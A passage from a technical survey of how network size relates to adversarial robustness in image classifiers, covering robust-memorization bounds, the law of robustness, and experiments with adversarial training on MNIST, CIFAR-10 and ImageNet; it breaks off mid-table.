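At the tiny ratio, the upper and lower bounds agree, and robustness requires no more parameters than plain memorization. At ρ = 0.5, the bounds differ by a factor of about 2,300, so the requirement could be anywhere from a fraction of a parameter per training point to several hundred.

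Most of the lower bound at ρ = 0.5 comes from the first layer. The argument uses a training set with one point at the origin and one at distance 1 along each of the d axes, where the origin has a different label from the rest. A first layer with m neurons, fewer than d, maps some directions to zero, so the network gives the same output for inputs that differ only along those directions. Some axis point always lies within √(m/d) of the subspace that these directions span. The balls around that point and the origin can together bridge a distance of ρ. If ρ is larger than √(m/d), the two balls contain a pair of inputs, one in each, that get the same output, so the network misclassifies one of them. To avoid this, m must be at least ρ²d. In the example, that means 25 neurons with 100 input weights each, or 2,500 of the 2,700 parameters.

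To prove the upper bounds, Kim and colleagues project the data to m dimensions. This can shrink the distances between points by a factor of about √(m/d), but the balls keep their radius, so they stay apart only if m is large enough relative to ρ²d. For tiny balls, about log n dimensions are enough. Kim and colleagues then lay a grid over the projected space so that each ball falls inside one cell, number the cells, and store each cell's label using the method of Vardi and colleagues.

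In the middle range, some balls straddle the boundary between cells, and the network may give wrong answers in a sliver of such a ball. Kim and colleagues accept these errors if a random point in the ball is almost certain to get the right label. But an attacker would search for the sliver instead of picking points at random, so this result doesn't establish adversarial robustness. An earlier construction achieves exact robust memorization in this range with about n parameters, or 10,000 in the example.

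That construction comes from *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2025), which studies layer width. The network of Vardi and colleagues is only 12 neurons wide, however many points it stores. Egosi and colleagues prove that networks of any depth whose width k is below d can't guarantee a robustness ratio ρ above a constant times n^(−2/k). With constant width, the balls must therefore shrink as the dataset grows. To keep ρ fixed, the width has to grow like log n, which is also enough as long as ρ is below about 1/√d. But the constant in the bound is 4,832, so at width 12 the theorem rules out nothing until n exceeds 10²².

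For larger balls, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) had already shown in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that about nd weights are enough for any ρ below 0.5. In the example, that is a million weights, fewer than the 6.3 million above. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Li and colleagues count only nonzero weights, whereas Kim and colleagues count every entry in the weight matrices.

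### Why √n parameters do not contradict the law

The law of robustness, under which a smooth fit needs about nd parameters, assumes weights of moderate size. It therefore doesn't rule out the robust network of Vardi and colleagues, which has only about √n parameters. Each weight in that network can have about √n binary digits, which makes some weights exponentially large. They prove that a network with so few parameters can't memorize the data without weights with that many digits. For a million points, the network would have on the order of 1,000 parameters with 1,000 bits each. At 32 bits per parameter, it would need at least 31,250 parameters, because a million arbitrary yes-or-no labels contain a million bits of information.

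The network is also not smooth. About √n weights with √n bits each hold n bits in total, so the logarithm of the number of functions they can represent is about n. Using this value in the proof of the law, with random inputs on a sphere and random labels, gives a Lipschitz constant of √d or more. Robust memorization allows the function to be this steep because the answer has to stay constant only inside the balls. At ρ = 0.000001, each ball has a millionth of the largest possible radius, and the function can take any values between the balls.

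### Robust test error

Robust memorization concerns only the training points. Li and colleagues also ask how large a network must be to achieve low robust test error. They assume that any two possible inputs from different classes are at least a distance s apart. They cite earlier measurements supporting this for real image datasets, where the attack limit is often much smaller than the distance between classes.

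Under this assumption a robust classifier always exists. It computes the distance from the input to the nearest possible member of each class and picks the closer class. It stays correct after any change to the input shorter than s/2, and we can write it as a function with a Lipschitz constant of 2/s. The difficulty lies in how large a network must be to compute this function.

Their main theorem says that the network may have to be exponentially large in d, even if a flat boundary separates the classes. The proof uses a grid:

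1. Place a grid of points on the plane where the last coordinate equals 1/2, with K = 1/s points along each of the other d − 1 coordinates. Neighbouring points are then at least s apart.
2. Label each of the K^(d−1) points +1 or −1 in any pattern.
3. Move the points labelled +1 slightly above the plane and the points labelled −1 slightly below it.

Without an attacker, classification is trivial because the last coordinate gives the label. But an attacker can remove this information by pushing every point back onto the plane. A robust classifier therefore has to compute the label of each grid point from its position, which means reproducing the whole pattern of labels.

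If networks with M parameters could do this for every pattern, one could combine their architectures into a single network with about M³ parameters that can produce all possible labellings of the grid. The VC dimension of this network is at most about the square of its parameter count, so M⁶ must be at least K^(d−1), and M at least K^((d−1)/6). For s = 0.1 and d = 61, this lower bound is 10¹⁰ parameters, and it grows tenfold with every six additional dimensions. Li and colleagues extend the argument to classifiers that make some errors. If all grid points are equally likely, a network below the exponential size has a robust test error above 10% on some pattern.

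This result gives direct theoretical support to claim (a), that no small model can be robust, because it concerns robust test error and not just the fit to training data. It also shows that the two can require very different model sizes, since about nd weights are enough to classify every attacked training input correctly. The proof covers any kind of model whose VC dimension grows at most polynomially with its number of parameters, including the usual feedforward networks.

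But it is a worst-case result. With s = 0.1 and d = 61, the hard patterns are lists of 10⁶⁰ labels, and almost all of them follow no rule. No learning method could infer such a pattern from a realistic training set, whatever the size of the model. The labels of photographs do follow regularities. People usually don't notice an attack within the 8/255 limit, so whatever they use to recognise a horse is still there after the attack. The theorem shows that distance between the classes doesn't by itself guarantee a small robust network, but it leaves open whether photographs require a huge one.

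Li and colleagues give a similar warning about a simpler theorem in their paper, and they leave open which realistic assumptions would make networks of polynomial size sufficient. They still conjecture that robust test accuracy is low in practice because of networks' limited expressive power rather than poor training methods. That conjecture needs evidence that natural labels are nearly as irregular as the hard patterns, which the theorem doesn't provide.

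They do consider one kind of structure, namely data on a curved surface with only k dimensions inside the d-dimensional space. A network whose size is exponential in roughly k, instead of d, is then enough. In the worst case, the network must still have at least about

$$\Big(s\sqrt{d/k}\Big)^{-k/2}$$

parameters, which is exponential in k if the distance s is small enough. However, these results assume that the attacker also stays on the surface. Someone who alters pixels independently will usually leave it, so the favourable half of the result doesn't cover ordinary attacks on images.

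For MNIST, we use d = 784 and the intrinsic dimension of about 10 that Li and colleagues cite in the formula. With an attack limit of 0.3, the assumption guarantees a robust classifier only if the classes are more than 0.6 apart. The minimum size is then less than one parameter, so the "exponential in k" bound gives no useful requirement for handwritten digits.

### From smooth fits to robust test error

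Bubeck and Sellke left open how a fit's smoothness relates to its robust test error. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies this question for squared error. Suppose a function with Lipschitz constant L has training error below the noise level σ², and an attacker can move each input by up to a distance r. The attack changes each output by at most Lr, so the training error under attack is at most (√(training error) + Lr)². On new data, the error under attack is at least σ², because no function can have error below the noise level even without an attacker.

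In the earlier example of an annotator who gets 10% of the labels wrong, σ² was 0.36 and the training error was 0.1. With L = 1 and r = 0.1, the training error under attack is at most 0.17, but the test error under attack is at least 0.36. So if the attack is weak enough, a smooth function that memorises noise always looks more robust on its training data than it is on new data. The lower bound of 0.36 applies to every function, including the best possible one. The result shows that the function overfits, which it does even without an attack, but not whether its test error under attack is close to 0.36 or far above it.

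More and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of order n^(1/d), matching that of Wu and colleagues. Their bound for functions with a small loss under attack depends on the attack radius and, for a fixed radius, levels off as n grows. The bound of Wu and colleagues also applies to these functions but keeps growing, so the dependence on the radius seems to come from the method of proof.

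These bounds don't include the number of parameters, and More and colleagues say that including it would require further assumptions about the data, such as isoperimetry. They haven't extended the results to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. They also don't prove that low robust test error requires a small Lipschitz constant, which would be necessary to prove claim (a) from the law of robustness.

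Bubeck and Sellke also bound the difference between training and test loss, and their bound is tighter for networks with fewer parameters. It assumes isoperimetric data and a loss that changes no faster than the network's output. For functions with Lipschitz constant L and p parameters, trained on n examples of dimension d, the difference is at most of order L√(p/(nd)), up to logarithms, plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n. An attack of length r adds at most Lr to the loss. So a smooth network with low training loss and far fewer than nd/L² parameters also has low test loss under attack.

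Here a small network is an advantage. The guarantee holds only below around nd/L² parameters, the size at which a smooth network could start to memorise noise. It is an open question whether a small, smooth network with low training loss exists for a given dataset, and there is no theoretical answer for photographs.

The required sizes below omit constants and logarithms.

| Setting | What the network must achieve | Required size | Source |
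|---|---|---|---|
| n separated points, any labels | Right label at each point | √n, with weights of about √n bits | Vardi and colleagues |
| n separated points, any labels | Right label in tiny balls, ρ up to 1/(5n√d) | √n + d | Kim and colleagues |
| n separated points, any labels | Right label in large balls, such as ρ = 0.5 | At least d·min(n, d) + √n; nd² is enough | Kim and colleagues |
| n separated points, two classes | Right label in balls with ρ below 0.5 | nd nonzero weights are enough | Li and colleagues |
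| Noisy labels, any bounded inputs | Smooth fit below the noise level | At least nε²; no proven extra cost for smoothness, but impossible at any size if n outgrows every exponential in d | Wu and colleagues |
| Noisy labels, isoperimetric inputs | Smooth fit below the noise level | nd | Bubeck and Sellke |
| Separated classes, worst case | Low robust test error | Exponential in d | Li and colleagues |
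| Separated classes on a k-dimensional surface, worst case | Low robust test error against attacks that stay on the surface | Exponential in k, for small enough s | Li and colleagues |
| Noisy labels, any bounded inputs | Small gap between robust training and test error | No parameter count | More and colleagues |

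## Theory of when extra parameters do not help

The law of robustness gives a minimum size for a network to fit the data smoothly. A larger network may be able to do so, but it can also fit the same data in many other ways. So claim (b), that a large model is robust with no further measures, depends on which fit ordinary training reaches.

### Two fits to the same data

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, compare two networks of the same size that fit the same data. The d training points lie one on each coordinate axis, √d from the origin. Half are labeled +1 and half −1. Both networks have one ReLU neuron per training point, and each neuron's output weight has the same sign as its point's label.

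In the first network, the neuron for training point x_j computes ReLU(2x_j·x/d − 1). It outputs 1 at x_j. At every other training point the ReLU's input is −1, so the neuron outputs 0 and still does after small changes to the point. An attacker has to move a point by more than √d/2 to flip the network's answer.

In the second network, the neuron computes ReLU(x_j·x/d). It also outputs 1 at x_j and 0 at the other training points, but those points now lie on its kink, where a tiny push can turn it on. Suppose an attacker pushes a point labelled +1 slightly towards all the points labelled −1 at once. This turns on d/2 neurons, which each contribute −4/d, so the output falls by 2, from 1 to −1. The push has length 2√2 in any dimension. For d = 10,000, the second network therefore fails at a distance of 2.8, while the first withstands any push of length up to 50.

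Ordinary training favours the second network because its weights are smaller. Classifiers usually minimise a loss that never quite reaches zero, so the weights keep growing after every training point has the right label, and only their proportions settle. Earlier theorems show that, with very small training steps, these proportions approach a stationary point of the problem

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f_\theta(x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every } i$$

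For a linear classifier, small weights put the decision boundary far from the data, which helps robustness. The example shows that this is not true with two layers.

Vardi and colleagues prove that the problem is general when the training points are few and nearly orthogonal. For m such points on a sphere of radius √d, with both labels well represented, every stationary point is a fragile network. An attacker can flip the answer at every training point by adding or subtracting, depending on the label, a single vector of length about √(d/m). That length doesn't grow with d when there are about d almost orthogonal points, and it grows like d^(1/4) when there are about √d random points. In both cases, some network with m neurons withstands changes of order √d. Such a network has about md parameters, as many as the law of robustness requires. But the theorem holds at every width, so even a far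 larger network can end up fragile.

In experiments on random data with as many points as dimensions, perturbations of almost the same size fooled networks of 100 to 8,000 neurons. Vardi and colleagues also trained networks on up to d^1.5 points in d dimensions, more than the theorem covers. A single short vector still flipped the network's predictions for all the points on which it was least confident, which made up at least 92% of the training set.

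These results refute claim (b) for a class of two-layer networks. The theorem applies to training that continues until the weights' proportions settle, and the experiments ran until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, so a network trained for less time might be less fragile. The results also cover only attacks on the training points. Robustness on new inputs is presumably harder to achieve, but the proof doesn't show this.

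*Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about new inputs for two-layer networks with weights between −1 and 1 that minimise the ordinary training loss exactly. Suppose that some network of width W can fit the training set confidently, but no network of that width can do so once an attacker adds an altered copy of each point. Then, given enough data, every loss-minimising network wider than W has robust test accuracy below a ceiling. The ceiling may be close to 100%, because the proven shortfall is divided by dW.

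The same paper gives an example in which extra width does help, though it doesn't involve an attacker. For some data, a network of a certain width can be 99% accurate, but every network of that width that minimises the training loss is at most 60% accurate, even with plenty of data. The data contain outliers, and a small network can fit them only by getting the general pattern wrong. A wide enough network can fit both the outliers and the pattern. So when small networks fail in training, the cause may be the training objective, which makes such failures even weaker evidence for claim (a).

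### Random features and the neural tangent kernel

Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, study two models for which the outcome of training has an exact formula. The first is the random features model, a two-layer network whose first-layer weights are random and never change. Training adjusts only the k output weights θ_j in

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\theta_j\,\phi(v_j\cdot x)$$

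where φ is the activation and the v_j are the random weights. The model has k parameters.

The second is the neural tangent kernel (NTK) model, which approximates a two-layer network as a linear function of its first-layer weights, near their random starting values. The output is still a nonlinear function of the input. With 2k neurons and d weights per neuron, the model has p = 2kd parameters. It is a good approximation to a very wide network whose weights hardly move during training.

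Both models are linear in their parameters, so training them with squared error is a form of linear regression. When there are more parameters than examples, many settings fit the data exactly, and gradient descent finds the one closest to the starting point.

Bombari and colleagues measure robustness by the sensitivity at a new input z:

$$S(z)=\|z\|\cdot\|\nabla_z f(z)\|$$

The sensitivity S is the length of the input z times the slope of the model at z. An attacker who changes z by 1% of its length can move the output by about S/100. Since the labels are of order 1, such a change is harmless when S is 2 but could flip the answer when S is 100. In this analysis, a model is robust if S stays bounded as the number of examples and the dimension grow. S describes a typical new input, which the Lipschitz constant does not, so it is closer to what robust test error measures. However, it depends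 only on the local slope, so it may not predict the effect of larger changes.

For random features trained on n examples with noisy labels, they prove that the sensitivity is at least of order n^(1/6), however many neurons there are. The theorem assumes that the inputs are isoperimetric, that the number of neurons far exceeds both n and d, and that n is below about d^1.5. The activation must also be smooth and have a nonzero average slope over Gaussian inputs. Tanh and a smoothed ReLU both qualify.

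The number of neurons, k, cancels out in the proof because the sensitivity depends on a product of two factors. One measures how strongly the features at the new input interact with the features of the training data, and it grows in proportion to k. The other comes from solving the regression and shrinks like 1/k. When n is at least d, the product is about d/√n, which is above n^(1/6) if n is below d^1.5. With 1,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions, d/√n is about 32, ignoring constants, whereas the law of robustness alone would allow a sensitivity of 0.1 for a model with 100 million neurons.

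Ordinary linear regression helps explain this number. If we fit a linear function to n noisy examples in d dimensions, the noise alone gives it a sensitivity of about d/√n. An activation with a nonzero average slope behaves partly like a linear function, so a random features model contains a linear regression on the d inputs. That part fits the noise in the same way no matter how many neurons the model has.

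An even activation, such as φ(x) = x², has no such part, because it falls on one side as steeply as it rises on the other. For the NTK model with an even activation, Bombari and colleagues prove that the sensitivity is at most of order √(nd/p), up to a logarithmic factor, which matches the minimum set by the law of robustness. Since p is 2kd, the model becomes robust once there are somewhat more neurons than examples. In this case, ordinary training finds a robust fit at about the size the law requires.

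The experiments suggest that the activation matters more than the choice between the two models. As either model grows, its sensitivity levels off with tanh but keeps falling with x². For the NTK model, the tanh plateau is about ten times as high as the values for x². A similar difference appears on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

However, the positive result applies only when the network has at least about as many neurons as examples and at most about as many as dimensions, so the training set can't be much larger than the dimension. CIFAR-10 falls outside this range because it has about 16 times as many training images as dimensions. With fewer neurons than examples, the proven limit weakens to about n/k, which leaves open whether such networks can be as smooth as the original two-layer conjecture allows.

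Neither theorem involves adversarial training, so both bear on claim (b). The claim fails at every size in the first theorem's family of models and holds under special conditions in the second's. The negative result also gives the rate at which sensitivity grows, but doesn't determine how large it is for a particular dataset. Growth like n^(1/6) is slow, since sensitivity is ten times as high for a million examples as for one.

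### Harmless overfitting under attack

Large models often fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well on new data, which researchers call benign overfitting. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, show that such a model can be very vulnerable to adversarial attacks even when the true function is not. They first study linear regression with more parameters than examples, where training picks the exact fit with the smallest coefficients.

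Suppose there are 1,000 examples. Each input has one strong component of typical size 1, which determines the label up to noise of typical size 1, and a million irrelevant components of typical size 0.001. The irrelevant components of one example form a vector of length about 1, and these vectors are nearly orthogonal across examples. Training can therefore fit each example's noise by adding a multiple of that example's vector to the model's coefficients. A new input is nearly orthogonal to all these vectors, so the fitted noise shifts its prediction by only about 0.03.

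But the 1,000 added vectors together have a length of about 32, so an attacker who moves an input by 0.1 in their direction shifts the prediction by about 3.2. If the true function has a slope of 1, the same attack can change its value by at most 0.1. Spreading the same irrelevant variation over ten million components instead of one million reduces the shift on ordinary inputs to about 0.01, but the attack still shifts the prediction by about 3.2. In this example, extra parameters make the model more accurate without making it more robust.

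Hao and Zhang prove the general version. As the number of examples grows, the ordinary error goes to zero while the error under attack goes to infinity, if the label noise isn't too small. Fitting the noise causes this, since the same procedure gives a robust model when there is no noise.

Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, does not fully solve this problem under further conditions on the data. No penalty strength then gives both a bounded error under attack and an ordinary error that shrinks as fast as it does without the penalty. Without these conditions, both can be possible, for example by dropping the weaker components when a few strong ones carry almost all the signal.

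Hao and Zhang also extend the vulnerability result to the NTK model with ReLU, for very wide networks and inputs with more dimensions than there are examples. This is compatible with the positive result for even activations, since the average slope of ReLU is 1/2. They say their findings disprove a conjecture that the law of robustness seemed to suggest, that overparameterised models which overfit harmlessly would also be robust. Claim (b) fails again, but the findings don't contradict the law itself, which only sets a minimum size.

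### Adversarially trained random features

Adversarial training penalises steepness around the training points, so one might expect it to remove these problems. *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) derives an exact formula for the robust test error of adversarially trained random features models, in the limit where the numbers of features, examples and dimensions grow in proportion. The true function is linear with a slope of 1, the inputs are Gaussian, and the attacker can move each input a distance of up to ε.

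Without an attacker, the test error is lowest when the number of features is infinite. With an attacker, when there are three examples per dimension, no label noise and ε up to 0.5, the error is lowest at a finite number of features, greater than the number of examples, and rises beyond it. In one setting with ε = 0.1 and at least 100 examples per dimension, the error rises with the number of features over the whole plotted range. Simulations with 300 examples in 100 dimensions agree closely with the formula.

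For ε of 1 or more, the trained model does worse at every size than a model that always outputs zero. Even the true function does no better than always outputting zero under such attacks, because an attack of length 1 can shift its output by 1, which is as much as that output typically varies.

Hassani and Javanmard don't isolate one cause for the rise, but part of their derivation suggests a mechanism. The robust test error is

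$$M^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\epsilon M s+\epsilon^2 s^2$$

where M is the typical size of the ordinary error on new inputs and s is the typical slope of the model. Adversarial training minimises a similar quantity on the training set, the average of (|error| + εs)². A model with many features can lower this average by fitting accidents of the sample, even if it becomes steeper in the process. On new inputs the smaller errors disappear, but the steeper slope remains. Hassani and Javanmard make a related point when they note that a robust model may have to give up fitting the training data exactly. Label noise can't be the whole explanation, since the rise also occurs without it.

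This is evidence against a strong version of claim (c), in which adding parameters to an adversarially trained model always helps. It can't be explained by the models being too small for the law of robustness. The inputs have length about √d, so an attack of fixed length is relatively weak, and the law requires only about n parameters against such attacks. The models range from well below that number to well above it.

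But the setting is unfavourable to large models. A linear function needs only d coefficients, so extra features are not needed to represent it. The first layer is also not trained, whereas a real network could learn better features through adversarial training. The result shows that more parameters can hurt robustness, but not whether they do so in image classifiers.

### Convergence proofs for wide networks

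Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) prove in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* that adversarial training can reach a low loss on its training set if the network is wide enough. This isn't obvious for deep networks, because the attacked images change at every step.

The proof treats training as a repeated game. At each step the attacker picks new altered inputs, which changes the loss function, and the trainer takes a gradient step. If every loss function is convex (bowl-shaped) in the parameters, then by a standard theorem the trainer's average loss eventually comes close to that of the best fixed choice of parameters. Neural network losses aren't convex, but the weights of a very wide network barely have to change to fit the data, and near their starting values the network is almost linear in them, so the theorem applies up to a small error.

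This shows that training does nearly as well as the best network near the starting point, but not that a robust network exists there. Gao and colleagues prove that one does for two-layer networks, but their argument can require a width exponential in the dimension d. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) reduces the width to a polynomial in d and (n/ε)^(1/γ), where ε is now the target loss. For inputs of length 1, γ can be as large as δ(δ − 2ρ), where δ is the smallest distance between two training points and ρ is the attacker's limit.

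Random points in high dimensions are about 1.2 apart in their setting, so with ρ = 0.05 the exponent 1/γ is about 0.7. If the two closest points are only 0.3 apart, the exponent is about 17, and (n/ε)^(1/γ) is about 10⁹⁵ for 50,000 examples and a target loss of 0.1. Zhang and colleagues checked 500 CIFAR-10 images and found that very few had a close neighbour. They suggest leaving out the few that do and accepting errors on them. The theorem leaves the degree of the polynomial open, so it only shows what is possible in principle.

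Together with the work of Vardi and colleagues, these proofs separate the effect of width from that of adversarial training. When training points are nearly orthogonal, ordinary training produces a fragile two-layer network at any width, while adversarial training achieves a low loss on attacked training points if the network is wide enough. This supports claim (c), but only on the training set and against the attack used in training, which may miss the most damaging change to an input.

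The proofs guarantee nothing about new inputs. To show that a robust network exists near the initial weights, Zhang and colleagues construct a function that outputs each training point's label close to that point and roughly zero elsewhere. This function is a lookup table, like the sum of bumps that attains the bound in the law of robustness. Training may well find a function that generalizes better, but we can't tell from a low robust training loss whether it has. For some data, low robust test error requires a network of exponential size, and in practice robust test error can rise while robust training error falls.

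Gao and colleagues also prove a lower bound that supports claim (a) for the training set. If a family of networks can robustly memorize any n points with any labels, provided that the balls around the points don't touch, its VC dimension must be at least of order nd, whereas about n log n is enough for plain memorization. Networks with a fixed number of layers therefore need about nd parameters, up to a logarithmic factor. Very deep networks, which can have a larger VC dimension for the same number of parameters, might need only about √(nd). Gao and colleagues note that, in experiments, extra capacity had improved robust accuracy on new data much less than it had improved the training loss.

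## Image classifiers of different sizes, with and without adversarial training

Theory leaves the practical question open, so researchers have also attacked trained image classifiers of different sizes.

### Large networks and untargeted distortions

Claim (b), that a large model is robust with no further measures, seems to get support from Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They tested 36 released image classifiers, with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters, on ImageNet. The average attack success rate, in percent, fell with the number of parameters p roughly as

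$$141.18-13.39\,\log_{10}p$$

This gives 42% for a network with 25.6 million parameters and 20% for one with 1.14 billion. If the line continued, it would reach zero at about 35 billion parameters.

However, none of the attacks in this average is tailored to the network being tested. Zimmerli and colleagues randomly shifted colours, contrast and brightness, laid half-transparent geometric patterns over the images, and manipulated images with objects from another photograph collection. They also used two standard test sets, one of corrupted photographs and one of artistic renditions such as drawings. Many of these changes are far more visible than anything within the 8/255 limit, but a network that classifies images correctly despite them can still fail under one small change computed from its gradient. The formula therefore describes average-case robustness, and Zimmerli and colleagues leave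 gradient-based attacks to future work.

The comparison isn't controlled either, because the larger models had usually been trained on more data, and the models also differed in architecture and training method. In a second fit that separates size from data, a tenfold increase in parameters lowers the success rate by 12.5 points, and a tenfold increase in data lowers it by only 0.5 points. But some individual models are far from the fitted line. One with 198 million parameters had a success rate of 16.8%, where the formula predicts 30%. The best evidence for an effect of size comes from the DINOv2 family, four networks trained on the same 142 million images. The success rate fell with size, to 10.3% for the largest network.

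Training on a specific distortion could make up for a network being much smaller. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned a network of 25.6 million parameters on images covered with geometric patterns. On similar images, it came closer to human accuracy than two ordinarily trained networks three and six times its size. The protection did not carry over to patterns in new colours.

### Large networks and gradient-based attacks

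Two studies ran gradient-based attacks on networks of different sizes that had no adversarial training. For *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, Borji (2022) trained 26 small convolutional networks, with roughly 10⁴ to 10⁶ parameters, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing pictures. Performance under one-step and 20-step attacks rose with size and then levelled off, and some larger networks did worse than smaller ones.

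Borji's main measure is the average of ordinary and robust accuracy, which can rise without any gain in robustness. If a larger network improves ordinary accuracy from 60% to 80% while robust accuracy stays at zero, the average rises from 30% to 40%. Borji checked for this by dividing by each network's ordinary accuracy, and the trend weakened but did not disappear.

Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, suspected that earlier studies contradicted one another because some attacks had failed unnoticed. They trained three architectures at ten widths each, two on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, and attacked 1,000 test images per network at increasing perturbation limits. They used a standard many-step attack and AutoAttack, which combines three gradient-based attacks with a gradient-free random search. An automated check for known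 types of attack failure found none. In all three architectures, wider networks made fewer errors under attack. In two of them, the networks with higher robust accuracy also had gentler slopes near the test images, as the law of robustness would suggest.

Size alone seems to help a little, which fits von Berg and colleagues' finding that wider networks tend to have decision boundaries farther from the data. But robustness is still very low at the usual limits on perturbation size. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared a standard residual network with one whose layers were ten times as wide, and so had roughly a hundred times as many parameters. After ordinary training, accuracy under a one-step attack was 27.5% for the narrow network and 32.7% for the wide one. Under a many-step attack, it was 0.8% and 3.5%.

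These results are compatible with those of Gupta and colleagues. A wider network may withstand slightly larger changes, which lowers its error rate under weak attacks. At 8/255, both networks fail on nearly every image.

The same is true of a much deeper network on ImageNet. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) took a 152-layer network trained on unaltered images, kept its image filters, and retuned only the layers that rescale signals, using attacked images. Accuracy under a 2,000-step attack was 0%. When they instead kept filters learned from attacked images and retuned the rescaling layers on unaltered ones, the network reached 73% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 78.9% from standard training. Ordinary training's filters are therefore not the only ones that give good accuracy. A large network can represent the robust filters, but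 ordinary training doesn't find them, much as in the two-layer example of Vardi and colleagues.

### How small networks fail under adversarial training

Adversarial training changes how a network's size affects its robustness. Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny convolutional network for MNIST, with two filters in its first layer, four in its second and then a layer of 64 neurons. They repeatedly doubled all these numbers and trained each network against a many-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The smallest networks gave every image the same label, while larger ones learned to classify attacked digits.

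Mądry and colleagues explain this geometrically. A straight line may be enough to separate two groups of points, but an attacker can move each point anywhere within a small square around it. The network then has to separate the squares, which can require a much more winding boundary. A network too small to represent such a boundary can lower its worst-case loss by giving every image the same answer, which no attack can change.

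The final MNIST network had 32 and 64 filters and a layer of 1,024 neurons. It reached 93.2% robust accuracy against 40 attack steps from one random starting point, and 89.3% against 100 steps from 20 starting points. This is the clearest case in which network size determines whether adversarial training works at all.

On CIFAR-10 the effect was much smaller. After adversarial training, the narrow residual network reached 43.7% robust accuracy and the wide one 45.8%, so a hundredfold increase in parameters added about two points. Accuracy on unaltered images rose more, from 79.4% to 87.3%. The attack used in training mattered far more than width. When Mądry and colleagues trained on one-step attacks, both networks had zero robust accuracy against a multi-step attack, because they had learned to handle only the limited set of altered images that a one-step attack produces.

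### Width, accuracy and stability

In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) gave a more critical account of width. They note that a network is correct under attack only if it classifies the unaltered image correctly and no permitted change alters its output. They call the share of images that meet the second condition perturbation stability. High stability doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a network that labels every image "cat" is perfectly stable.

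Their training objective separates the two conditions:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\Big(L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big)-L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)\Big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is the increase in loss that an attacker can cause, weighted by λ. With λ = 1, the ordinary losses cancel, leaving the loss used in Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. TRADES, a popular variant, replaces the increase in loss with a measure of how much the attack changes the network's output probabilities.

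Wu and colleagues trained 34-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with TRADES at widths 1, 5 and 10. At the usual setting, λ = 6, stability fell as width increased, from 69.3% to 68.3% to 67.3%. Robust accuracy rose from 47.8% at width 1 to 54.5% at width 5 and was 54.2% at width 10, a difference within the noise. Practitioners often tuned λ on a small network to save computing time and reused the value on a large one, so their experiments would underestimate what the large network can do.

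When Wu and colleagues tuned λ separately for each width, the wider networks needed higher values, and width helped throughout. These are the best results under a 20-step attack:

| Width | Best λ | Ordinary accuracy | Stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 73.8% | 71.9% | 48.0% |
| 5 | 12 | 81.6% | 72.0% | 55.6% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% |

Stability is almost the same in all three rows, with the attack success rate falling only from about 35% to 31%. The wider networks are more robust because they classify more images correctly at that level of stability. Most of the gain comes between widths 1 and 5. Doubling the width to 10, which roughly quadruples the number of parameters, adds less than one point.

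The advantage of a higher λ persisted under AutoAttack, so it wasn't an artefact of a weak test. The network of width 10 reached 54.7% robust accuracy when trained with a method that adjusts λ automatically, compared with 53.1% with standard TRADES.

Wu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the loss of stability. They prove that near its random starting weights, a network with m neurons per layer and H layers has a slope of at most order √(mH). This upper bound allows wider networks to be steeper but doesn't show that they are. Their measurements are better evidence, since the steepest slopes they found during training increased with width. Gupta and colleagues saw gentler slopes in many of their wider networks, but they used ordinary training, which has no term with a fixed λ to balance stability against accuracy.

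### Depth, data and training recipes

Xie and Yuille tested the effect of adding layers by adversarially training very deep networks on ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. Going from 152 to 338 layers raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points, while with ordinary training the same change raised accuracy by only 0.5 points. Robustness kept improving up to 638 layers, well after ordinary accuracy had levelled off. They conclude that networks considered deep for ordinary classification are still shallow for adversarial training.

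Their robust accuracies, around 40%, look high for such a loose limit because their attacker had to make the network give one particular wrong label, chosen at random from a thousand classes. In most other tests, any mistake counts. The gain from depth is also small compared with the effect of a simple change in training. The 152-layer network scored 20.9% when its training batches mixed attacked and unaltered images, and 39.2% when Xie and Yuille removed the unaltered ones. They attribute the difference to the rescaling layers, which estimate averages over each batch and do so badly when the batch mixes two kinds of image.

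Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) made the most systematic comparison on CIFAR-10 in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. They trained more than 150 robust networks, varying size, data and recipe. For some, they added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier and taken from a large web collection. Their improved recipe combines TRADES with an activation function smoother than ReLU and a running average of the network's weights during training. All figures below are for the 8/255 limit and for AutoAttack or a very similar set of attacks.

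| Parameters | Extra images | Recipe | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 million | None | Basic | 50.8% |
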